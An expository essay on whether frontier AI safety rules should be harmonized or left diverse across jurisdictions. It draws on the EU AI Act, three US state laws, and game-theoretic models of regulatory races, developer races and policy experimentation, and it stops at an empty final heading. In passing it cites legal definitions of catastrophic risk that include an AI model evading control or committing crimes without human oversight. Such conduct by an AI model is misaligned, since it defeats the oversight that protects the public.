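# Regulatory Diversity versus Harmonization as a Strategy for AI Safety

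## What regulatory diversity and harmonization mean

Regulatory diversity means that jurisdictions apply different safety rules to the same kind of AI system or developer. For example, one state might give a company 15 days to report a dangerous malfunction while another gives it three. Harmonization means that jurisdictions deliberately adopt the same or equivalent rules, either fully or on chosen points. The two states would then set the same reporting deadline, though their other rules might still differ. The choice between diversity and harmonization most affects frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, because they sell across borders and face many sets of rules at once.

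Regulatory diversity lets a company look for the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, and a government that fears losing the company may relax its own rules in response. Under harmonization, a mistake in the shared rules affects every jurisdiction that adopted them. Much of the evidence on how large these risks are comes from industries other than AI.

### Who regulates frontier AI in December 2026

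The European Union regulates AI under its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission of those models and to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they pose. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, seek access to a model for testing, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the top fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but these powers remain in force. China regulates AI through several smaller measures. Xiaotong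 Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku, 2026) lists an amended Cybersecurity Law that brought AI into national law in January 2026, interim measures for generative AI services, labeling rules for synthetic content, and a trial guideline of April 2026 under which government departments organize expert review of high-risk AI work.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly. Three states have passed their own laws: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose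 main duties start in 2028. All three define a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They place heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that state lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), considers the three states' laws together a de facto national framework.

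### From identical rules to full independence

The deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, is a convenient test case because it is a single number on which the three state laws differ. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require notice within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The table shows what would happen to these deadlines under five possible arrangements.

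| Arrangement | What it means | What would happen to the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Every state enforces the same requirement | All three states move to one deadline, say 72 hours |
| Ceiling | No state may exceed a shared requirement | With the ceiling at 15 days, New York and Illinois must relax; a state with no reporting rule changes nothing |
| Common minimum (floor) | Each state may exceed a shared requirement but not undercut it | With the floor at 15 days, New York and Illinois keep 72 hours; a state with no reporting rule must write one |
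| Mutual recognition | One state accepts compliance with another's rules, or another regulator's approval, in place of its own | New York accepts a report that meets California's schedule, and California accepts one that meets New York's |
| Full independence | Each state applies its own rule and ignores the others | A developer active in all three states must satisfy every deadline |

People use "harmonization" for any of the first four rows, so two people who both call for "a single national standard" may want opposite things. A floor raises the weakest rules and leaves the strictest alone, while a ceiling lowers the strictest rules and requires nothing of a state that has none.

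Member states cannot go below the AI Act's duties, and its opening recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, bar them from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorizes it. The result is nearly identical rules on the matters it covers. According to the recitals, the European Union took this approach because some member states had begun exploring their own rules and it feared that diverging laws would split its internal market. Some variation remains because national labor law and laws protecting minors still apply where they are not specific to AI.

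The weakness of mutual recognition is that if New York accepted compliance with any other state's rules, a developer could satisfy New York by following the most lenient state's. The usual remedy is a test of equivalence. Each of the three state laws has a one-way version of this test. A state agency can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter, and a developer may then comply by following the federal rules. In Illinois, the federal rules must also require comparable audits. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would treat a developer that has produced a suitable safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.

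Tshilidzi Marwala, writing for the United Nations University in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), favors recognition at the international level, largely because he thinks a single global AI regulator is unlikely to form. He wants governments to agree on core safety standards and then accept certificates based on them. This requires much less uniformity than identical laws would, but governments must still agree on what counts as safe.

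Full independence between regulators does not necessarily make developers behave differently in each jurisdiction. Crowell & Moring advise developers to design their incident response around the most stringent timeline and to run one compliance program for all three states. A developer that follows this advice applies the strictest rule everywhere.

### Between countries, and within a federation or union

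The question arises at two levels, with different tools available at each. Within a federation or union, a higher government can preempt, or displace, the laws of a lower one. Congress could pass an AI statute that overrides California's, which already provides that it gives way to the extent that federal law preempts it. States also preempt local laws. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California displaces local rules on catastrophic AI risk that date from January 2025 or later. The effect of preemption depends on what the higher government puts in place of the laws it removes. Congress could set a floor, set a ceiling, or put nothing in their place, which would leave every state equally unregulated.

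States can also harmonize by copying one another, without any higher authority. New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each legislature can still depart from the original, as Illinois did with its audits.

No higher government can impose common rules on the United States, China and the EU. Governments can negotiate or copy each other's rules, but one with a large market can also act alone through a market-access rule, which applies to whatever companies sell or use in its territory, wherever they made it. Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, so a San Francisco laboratory that offers its model in Paris is covered. New York's law likewise covers frontier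 models that operate even partly in the state.

Companies sometimes follow a large market's strict access rules worldwide because making separate versions of a product would cost more. This is called the Brussels effect. For example, a developer that must run extra safety tests before selling a model in Europe may sell the same tested model in Canada and Japan if a separate European version is too expensive. This is not strictly harmonization, because Canada and Japan have not adopted the rule, and the company can stop following it there if separate versions become cheap.

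The same law can count as harmonization within a region and as diversity globally. The EU's AI Act replaced what might have become 27 national regimes with a single regime that differs from the American and Chinese ones.

### Why AI safety differs from most product regulation

Most product rules mainly protect people who live where the product is sold. If a country tolerates badly wired toasters, its own households suffer most of the fires, and a neighbor with better rules loses little. Harm from frontier AI is less likely to stay in the country whose rules allowed it. The three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime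 that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Any of these incidents can cause harm across borders. For example, a model trained under lax rules in one country can help someone there attack a hospital network in another. The EU's definition of systemic risk, which governs Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, also depends on harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". A country with excellent rules is therefore still exposed to harm from countries with poor ones, which is the main safety argument for a common minimum standard.

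The other difference is that engineers can specify safe wiring, but nobody yet knows very well which rules work for AI. California's law requires each large developer to describe its own danger thresholds and safeguards, rather than specifying what a safe model is, and lets the state fine a developer that departs from its published framework. Because the technology keeps changing, the law also directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year from 2027. The reach of the harm therefore favors a common rule, but the limited knowledge of what works is a reason to hesitate before fixing the rule's details for everyone.

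### Four claims to test

The disagreement over the two strategies rests on four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

*Differing rules invite regulatory arbitrage*, in which a company arranges where or how it operates so that weaker rules apply to it. Marwala's AI example is a developer that faces strict stress tests in one country and moves its development to another. Market-access rules limit this, because a developer that leaves France but keeps selling there must still comply with the AI Act. It can still skip or delay entering the market, or do its riskiest work somewhere the rule does not apply. How much that matters depends on how much of the danger arises before a sale, in training and in a company's internal use of its own models. All three state laws treat internal use as a source of catastrophic risk, so the gap is not trivial.

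Regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to places with looser rules, does not necessarily make governments weaken their rules. Companies might move without any government responding, or a government might relax its rules for fear of a departure that would never have happened. The feared outcome is a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken rules in turn to attract or keep business and all end up worse off than if they had held firm. Suppose one country drops mandatory testing to attract an AI laboratory, a second drops it to keep its own, and the laboratories stay where they were. Neither country then requires testing. A government that repeals a test because it found the test useless is not taking part in such a race, although the two can look alike from outside.

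*Differing rules produce useful learning.* Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California will not, but this difference may not work as an experiment because the same few developers operate in both states. A company may well use the framework audited for Illinois everywhere, so there may be no unaudited group for comparison. Audits in Illinois could still show whether outside auditors can do the job at all and what they find. Learning also requires someone to record results and someone else to act on them. The three states will each publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, with first reports due in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

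*One standard spreads and preserves mistakes.* This argument combines two problems. One is shared error, where a mistake in a common rule makes it fail at the same time in every place that adopted it. For example, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, which Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* gives as 10^25, would catch it. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

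Lock-in occurs when a rule stays in force after better ones are known because changing it is too slow or costly. Compute thresholds are an obvious candidate. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold that covers only frontier models today would soon cover many others. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making rules easier to amend. The European Commission can amend the EU's criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, without passing a full new law, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. A single standard that can be revised quickly might therefore stay up to date longer than several separate laws that can't.

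## Models of competition between jurisdictions

The argument that competition between governments serves people well goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout. Economists had held that no market could reveal how much people want a public good such as policing, because a rational person understates their demand in the hope that others will pay. Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) argued that local governments can avoid this problem because people can move. A family willing to pay taxes for good schools picks a suburb that provides them, while someone who prefers a municipal golf course picks another. Their choice of where to live reveals what they want, much as a purchase does. The more communities there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person comes to getting what they want.

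If the argument carries over to AI, it favors regulatory diversity. A country whose citizens fear AI accidents could keep strict rules, a country more eager for new products could keep loose ones, and neither would have to compromise. *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (Radaelli, 2004) notes that scholars have extended Tiebout's model to international regulation in this way, but that the conditions for an efficient result are rare even in integrated markets.

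Tiebout's model explicitly assumes that people can move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them down. It also assumes that each community has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and that no community's services help or harm its neighbors. Tiebout conceded that the last assumption often fails. A town gains if its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and loses if its neighbor polices badly. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated," and he gave the state police and the FBI as examples.

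Another problem with applying Tiebout's model to frontier AI is that it assumes the people who move live with the services they choose. A developer that picks a jurisdiction for its loose rules does not bear most of the harm those rules allow, so its move reveals very little about what the residents want.

### A race between two jurisdictions

The usual reply to Tiebout is that governments will compete by weakening protections. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) describes a version that the legal scholar Richard Revesz set out to reject. Two identical states start with the right level of pollution control, say seven on a ten-point scale. One lowers its standard to attract the other's factories, the other does the same to win them back, and both end at four. They have the same factories, wages and tax revenue as before, but more pollution. This is a prisoner's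 dilemma, in which each state has a reason to lower its standard even though both are worse off when both do.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the result occurs. Two jurisdictions each choose strict or lax safety rules for AI developers. If only one is lax, it draws business worth 3 from the other. Each lax jurisdiction also causes expected harm of 4, split equally between the two. If both are strict, both get 0. If only one is lax, it gains 3 and suffers 2, for a total of 1, while its strict neighbor loses 3 and suffers 2, for a total of -5. If both are lax, no business moves, and each suffers 2 from its own laxity and 2 from its neighbor's, for a total of -4.

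Each jurisdiction does better with lax rules, whatever its neighbor does. Lax rules yield 1 instead of 0 if the neighbor is strict, and -4 instead of -5 if the neighbor is lax. Both jurisdictions therefore choose lax rules and get -4, although they would each get 0 if both were strict. A common minimum standard would give each of them 0, so both would have reason to sign it, but each would still gain by quietly failing to enforce it.

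The table below starts from these numbers and shows what happens under other assumptions. Mutual strictness yields 0 for both in every row.

| Assumption | Lax alone | Strict against a lax neighbor | Both lax | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 | -5 | -4 | Laxity |
| Each bears all the harm it causes | -1 | -3 | -4 | Strictness |
| Relocation gains nothing | -2 | -2 | -4 | Strictness |
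| Relocation gains 1 instead of 3 | -1 | -3 | -4 | Strictness |
| Relocation gains 5, and each bears all the harm it causes | 1 | -5 | -4 | Laxity |

With the original numbers, a race needs both mobile business and harm that spills over. If either is missing, a jurisdiction does better to stay strict even if its neighbor does not. Every version needs mobile business, but the bottom row shows that not every version needs spillovers. The original example needs them because the business (3) is worth less than the harm (4). If the business is worth more than the harm, two jurisdictions can race even when all the harm stays at home, as the states did in Revesz's pollution story.

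A jurisdiction gains from lax regulation when the business it attracts is worth more than the part of the harm that its officials take into account. Spillovers reduce that part, but other factors can too, and economists and lawyers disagree about them.

### Why the models disagree

Revesz relied on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab to reject the race-to-the-bottom theory. In that model, looser environmental rules attract capital, and capital raises wages. Each state relaxes its rules until the extra wages are no longer worth the extra pollution to its residents, so competition between states is efficient. Swire traces this result to three assumptions: pollution stays inside the state that produces it, officials can measure all the costs and benefits, and officials do what their citizens want. He also points out that states in the model never base their choices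 on what other states do. A prisoner's dilemma therefore can't arise in the model, so the model is weak evidence that one doesn't arise between real states.

None of the three assumptions fits frontier AI well. The harm crosses borders. To measure the effects of a looser rule, officials would have to know how much business it would bring, what that business is worth, how much danger it adds and how their citizens would weigh the business against the danger. Nobody can currently estimate the harm, set at 4 in the example, with much confidence. Officials may also give more weight to a few companies that know exactly what a rule costs them than to a large public whose members would each benefit slightly. If all the harm is local but officials count only half of it, they will see a gain of 3 against a harm of 2 and relax the rule, just as if half the harm had fallen abroad.

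Governments can also regulate too strictly. Swire gives the example of local opposition strong enough to block a facility whose benefits exceed its costs, which he treats as a race to the bottom in reverse. Similarly, a government that overestimates a danger from AI could keep an expensive rule that prevents little harm.

Because of that possibility, Swire asks separately whether competition makes rules laxer and whether the laxer rules are worse. The phrase "race to the bottom" implies both. In a long debate over US corporate law, both sides agreed that competition between states had loosened the rules, but William Cary thought this hurt shareholders and Ralph Winter thought it helped them. The two-jurisdiction example assumes that laxer rules are worse, because it leaves out the cost of complying. If the strict rule cost each jurisdiction's companies 5 and prevented harm of 4, dropping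 it everywhere would leave each jurisdiction better off by 1. Evidence that governments relaxed their AI rules under competitive pressure would therefore show a race to the bottom only if the rules were worth keeping.

### How a market-access rule changes the game

A market-access rule makes lax regulation less effective at attracting mobile business, because a developer that relocates saves less if the strict rule still covers its sales. The rule can work even if relocation still has some benefit. In the example, strictness becomes the better choice for a jurisdiction once the gain from attracting business falls below 2, the share of the harm that a lax jurisdiction bears itself.

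Swire discusses a stronger version of this effect, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect. Any company that wants to sell cars in California must meet the state's emission limits, wherever its factory is. Once it has paid to do so, it has less reason to oppose the same limits at home, and it may even support them because they burden rivals that have not adapted. Strict rules can then spread without agreement between governments.

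Swire's main objection is that this effect works for products but not for processes. California can keep out a dirty car, but it has little power over the smoke from a car factory in Nevada. It would need Nevada's permission to inspect the factory, and both US constitutional law and international trade law limit its ability to turn away goods because of how they were made. The effect also weakens when buyers can easily shop elsewhere, or when the strict jurisdiction is too small for sellers to care about.

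In these terms, a released AI model is like the car, while training and internal use are more like the factory, so market-access rules regulate those activities poorly. Lawmakers can try to address this by making good conduct during development a condition of later sale. That gives them leverage over companies that plan to sell, but they must still check what happened in a laboratory abroad, and they have the least leverage over a developer that keeps its most dangerous system to itself.

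### Adding the companies' moves

In the two-jurisdiction example, companies do nothing except follow the looser rule. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a longer game in which companies and governments respond to each other.

One model begins with a single government deciding whether to regulate. If it does, companies can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the country's customers. The government can then tolerate the evasion, enforce the rule more strictly, or extend its law to conduct outside its territory. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, and companies leaving the market.

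Evading regulation is easier for digital services than for goods that customs officers can seize. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense in copyright law, and then showed snippets to readers in Europe. AI developers might do something similar by training models outside the EU. The EU's AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training elsewhere. Governments sometimes close such gaps. After a US court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever they store it. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond like this.

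In a game with several countries, a company can share the gains from relocating with its host, for example through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules loose. Lancieri and colleagues describe Ireland's treatment of technology companies this way and add that Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Governments may also see a technology as a contest between nations and write rules that favor their own companies. The result depends mostly on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much companies lose by making separate versions of a product.

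| Global outcome | When it arises | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting to each country is cheap, and governments accept some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| International harmonization | Differences are costly, and governments are close enough to bridge them | Antitrust review of mergers |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Companies want a single product, and other governments don't mind the strict market's rule | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers on iPhones |
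| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost in scale | Rules on online content |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. In a shorter account of the article, they call this "strategic fragmentation", in which governments keep control of what they consider vital, such as computing infrastructure or training data, and cooperate where common rules bring clear economic benefits. They doubt that either a Brussels effect or global harmonization will emerge, because governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Blocs of friendly countries, such as the United States and Europe, might still align some rules. A broad consensus that AI threatens humanity could change the forecast, as could rising costs of fragmentation. They also warn that companies might persuade governments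 to harmonize on very weak rules, which would be a race to the bottom.

The forecast of fragmentation depends on a judgment that governments value autonomy in AI more than the savings from a common market. The game has no numerical payoffs, and the paper calls its four outcomes "stylized" and impermanent. The judgment is plausible, but someone who disagreed with it could use the same game to predict harmonization. The paper also compares the outcomes mainly by national preferences and economies of scale. It describes multiple local regimes as "the good version of a multipolar world", which is reasonable for product warranties but much less so if a lax regime can cause a disaster elsewhere.

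Stylized games can still show that a conclusion depends on a particular assumption and identify which policy would change the players' incentives. They cannot show whether relocation is worth 3 or 0.3, or how often governments respond to it. Radaelli criticizes the simple race models because their governments react mechanically, as if they had no institutions of their own. He adds that companies need to understand foreign rules before they can exploit them, so arbitrage may be easier between fairly similar systems than between very different ones. Measuring how strong these effects are requires evidence from real industries.

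### Races between AI developers

Safety rules for AI may also slow developers down. A government that enforces such rules alone risks losing a place at the frontier, as well as jobs and tax revenue, if developers relocate. Several economists have modeled this kind of race, though mostly between companies.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part,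 so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy 2026). This gives companies a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone, since such rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the benefit of a common rule with a model in which three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes two starting values, a race of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one rule set the share of computing power that every lab spends on making its models more capable, at the level best for the labs jointly, the race would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the scenario, but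 the comparisons within the model are informative. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

The two forces in Gan's model resemble those in the jurisdictional race. Labs compete for a commercial prize, as jurisdictions compete for business, and each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. The contest's share falls to 65 percent when he averages over both orders of removal, and to 44 percent if he also starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. So it is hard to say in general which force matters more.

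What a common rule requires matters at least as much as how widely it applies. In Gan's model, if every lab must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but can otherwise race, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Even a perfectly harmonized safety requirement could therefore leave most of the danger in the model in place.

Other assumptions make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while a safety threshold steadily rises. If capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back can each be an equilibrium, and at high levels mutual racing no longer is. Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it, whereas these firms watch each other and can change speed at any time,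 so a firm that slows down can respond if its rival does not. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. This suggests that a shared disclosure rule could help even if governments cannot agree on how fast developers may go.

Some behavioral evidence suggests that rivalry affects safety choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Companies and governments may not behave the same way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modeling, objects that existing models mostly assume an arms race or a single winner and neglect the social setting, including scrutiny of companies by users and regulators.

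### Where the regulators are in these models

The players in the models by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are companies. In these models, a common rule is imposed from outside, and no government has to decide whether to adopt or undercut it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does make those two countries the players, but as rivals pursuing AGI, not as regulators competing for developers.

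*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators with interests of their own, alongside AI developers and users. In the basic version of the model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs money, so they end up not enforcing them. Regulators can come to enforce the rules if they are rewarded for catching unsafe developers. They can also do so if regulation is cheap enough and users trust an AI system only when its regulator has a good record. A common standard could fail in the same way if the agencies responsible for it had nothing to gain from enforcing it.

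In *Both eyes open* (2023), regulators compete for AI companies, but they are private bodies licensed by a government that can require every company to choose one of them. No government has such authority over the United States, China and the EU. Lancieri and colleagues describe rival governments writing rules for companies that can relocate, but without equations. Alalawi and colleagues identify competition between "different regulatory blocs" as future work. They propose a model of loosely connected islands, in which developers move toward rules they prefer and regulators copy the islands that do better.

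## Models of policy experiments and shared errors

The standard argument for regulatory diversity as a way of learning comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a 1925 Oklahoma law that let a state commission refuse a license for a new ice plant where the town did not need one. Brandeis thought the Court should have let Oklahoma try the law. He did not claim to know that such controls worked, and he conceded that extending them to other industries might do more harm than good. But he argued that science and invention owed a great deal to trial and error, and that in a federal system "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

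This assumes that some state will volunteer to go first and that a failed experiment will hurt only the people who chose it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### Who goes first

A government that tries a new rule suffers the consequences if the rule fails, but if it works, every other government can copy it without taking the same risk. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians who want to stay in office will therefore experiment less than the idea of states as policy laboratories suggests. Each government waits for another to take the risk, which economists call free-riding.

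States do copy each other's laws. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The errors rule out independent invention, but they also make it hard to believe that anyone had studied how well the law worked. Most cases offer no such evidence of copying. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, credit the political scientists Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter with showing that states learning from each other often look just like states reaching the same conclusion separately.

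Callander and Harstad's model has two districts, which can stand for states or countries. Each district first chooses a policy to work on, such as a stricter or looser version of a safety rule. It then decides whether to experiment with that policy, at a cost k. An experiment succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Both districts see the results, and each then adopts either its own policy or its neighbor's.

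Suppose the districts want the same thing and work on the same policy, with p = 0.5 and k = 0.3. If both experiment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75, and both can use the result, so each has an expected payoff of 0.75 - 0.3 = 0.45. If only one experiments, its expected payoff is 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2, while its neighbor copies any success and has an expected payoff of 0.5. The table shows one district's expected payoffs.

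| | Neighbor experiments | Neighbor waits |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0 |

A district does better to experiment if its neighbor is waiting, and to wait if its neighbor is experimenting. So one district experiments and the other free-rides, for a joint value of 0.7, although they would get 0.9 if both experimented. If the neighbor is already experimenting, a district's own experiment helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which happens with probability p(1 - p), or 0.25 here. The district's expected benefit is therefore less than the cost of 0.3, even though the combined benefit to both districts, 0.5, is more than the cost.

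### Why differences help, and how they go wrong

A district has less reason to free-ride when its neighbor's policy would suit it badly. Suppose a district loses 0.2 by adopting its neighbor's favorite policy instead of its own. Waiting is now worth 0.4, because a copied success is worth only 0.8. Experimenting is also worth 0.4, so both districts are willing to experiment, and their joint value is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for two identical districts. Callander and Harstad prove that, if the cost of experimenting is low enough, the best level of difference is the one just large enough to deter free-riding.

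But a district can also create the difference on purpose. Suppose copying loses only 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.45 and experimenting 0.425, so districts free-ride again. A district can stop its neighbor from waiting by working on a policy the neighbor would dislike, even if the district itself likes that policy a little less. If the loss from a poor fit rises with the square of the distance, the two districts end up with policies twice as far apart as their preferences. Both then experiment, and each gets 0.375. Each would get 0.425 if they could commit to experimenting with their favorite policies. They would do best if each moved toward the other by a quarter of the distance between their preferences, because a success in one district would then be more useful in the other.

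In a weaker and more believable version of the result, legislatures don't deliberately write AI bills that their neighbors can't use, but they gain nothing by making their bills easy to borrow. A state could write an audit rule around its own agencies and definitions and learn that audits work, while other states remain unsure whether the lesson applies to them.

### Harmonizing after the experiments

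In a second version of the model, a central government makes both districts adopt the same policy once the results are known. It picks the policy that succeeded or, if both or neither did, the one that suits the median voter better. At that point harmonization is inefficient, because a district may have to give up a policy that worked for a successful one it likes less. The benefit comes earlier, because a district that expects harmonization has a reason to experiment, so that its neighbor's policy isn't forced on it, and to choose something moderate enough to win. Callander and Harstad describe this as a tournament, in contrast to Brandeis's laboratory.

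Whether the tournament improves incentives depends on how likely experiments are to succeed. If the neighbor will probably fail, a district that succeeds gets a better policy and avoids the risk of having to adopt a failed one. If the neighbor will probably succeed, a district's own success is worth less, since the government may choose the neighbor's policy anyway. With p at one third and k at one quarter, independent districts will both experiment with their favorite policies only if the loss from a poor fit is at least 0.25. If they expect harmonization, a loss of 0.17 is enough. Over the range that Callander and Harstad compare in this example, the tournament leaves the districts better off when the loss from a poor fit is less than about 0.12. Above that, the harm from forced uniformity outweighs the benefit of the extra experimentation.

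These conditions are quite restrictive. In the basic model, harmonization is never the better choice if p is 0.5 or more, so it would not help the districts in the table. It is also never better once the number of districts reaches 1/p, because another district will probably succeed. For the EU's 27 member states, harmonization could be better only if an experiment had less than a 4 percent chance of success. However, harmonization is better if the districts gain enough simply from having the same policy, for example because companies then need only one compliance program.

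Paying whoever goes first also encourages experimentation, without requiring uniformity. In the example with identical districts, if a copier had to pay 0.1 to the district it copied from, waiting would be worth 0.45, the same as experimenting, so both districts would be willing to experiment. A federal grant to the first state that tests a new AI audit requirement would have a similar effect. Callander and Harstad find that if the payment can be set freely, independent districts with payments always do better than harmonized ones.

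### Experiments run from the center

In the models so far, the central government only picks the policies that succeed. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, dispute that only decentralized systems can experiment locally. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes that the British government had run in selected areas over the previous five years, and the Soviet Union and China ran regional experiments too. Cai and Treisman instead ask which system gives politicians better reasons to experiment.

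Their model has three districts, and a policy lasts for two periods. Suppose a successful policy yields 1 in each period, a failed one yields -2 in the first period and is then dropped, and the probability of success is 0.4. A district that experiments alone expects -0.8 in the first period and 0.4 in the second, a net loss of 0.4, so none will do it. But each of the other two districts could copy a success and would expect to gain 0.4, so the experiment is worth 0.4 to the three together, a gain they miss when each decides independently.

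Cai and Treisman conclude that central governments usually experiment too much and independent local governments too little. With three districts, a national candidate needs to win only two, and can win them by offering to try something risky on the third. The gap widens as districts are added, because the expected number of local experiments levels off as more districts wait for each other, while the number run by the central government keeps growing.

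Harm that crosses borders can lead districts to experiment too much rather than too little. If the chance of success rises to 0.6, a district gains 0.4 by experimenting alone. If the experiment also does damage worth 1 to each of its two neighbors, each neighbor loses 0.4 even after copying any success. The district still experiments, although the three districts together lose 0.4. Dropping safety tests for frontier AI could easily be an experiment of this kind.

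Strumpf reaches a more mixed conclusion because he assumes that a central government must apply one policy everywhere, which he thinks is realistic because regions resist being singled out for the least attractive experiment. On that assumption, the central government experiments more when regions are numerous or similar, but independent regions may do better when there are several new policies to try, because each region learns more by trying something different from its neighbor than by repeating the same policy. Cai and Treisman find that independent regions can instead all choose the same experiment if it looks much more promising than the rest. Which result applies therefore depends partly on whether there is an obvious favorite. California, New York and Illinois all chose to require published safety frameworks, which looks more like a case with a favorite.

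Finding a good policy can also be hard regardless of incentives. *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) uses mathematical and computer models of organizations whose units search for solutions in parallel and combine what they find. The benefit of parallel search rises and then falls as the problem gets harder, plausibly because one competent regulator will solve an easy problem without help and most parallel searches will fail on a very hard one. Nobody can say with much confidence where frontier AI safety lies on this scale of difficulty. Cai and Treisman add that a central government, where one exists, could also run parallel searches.

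### When one rule fails everywhere

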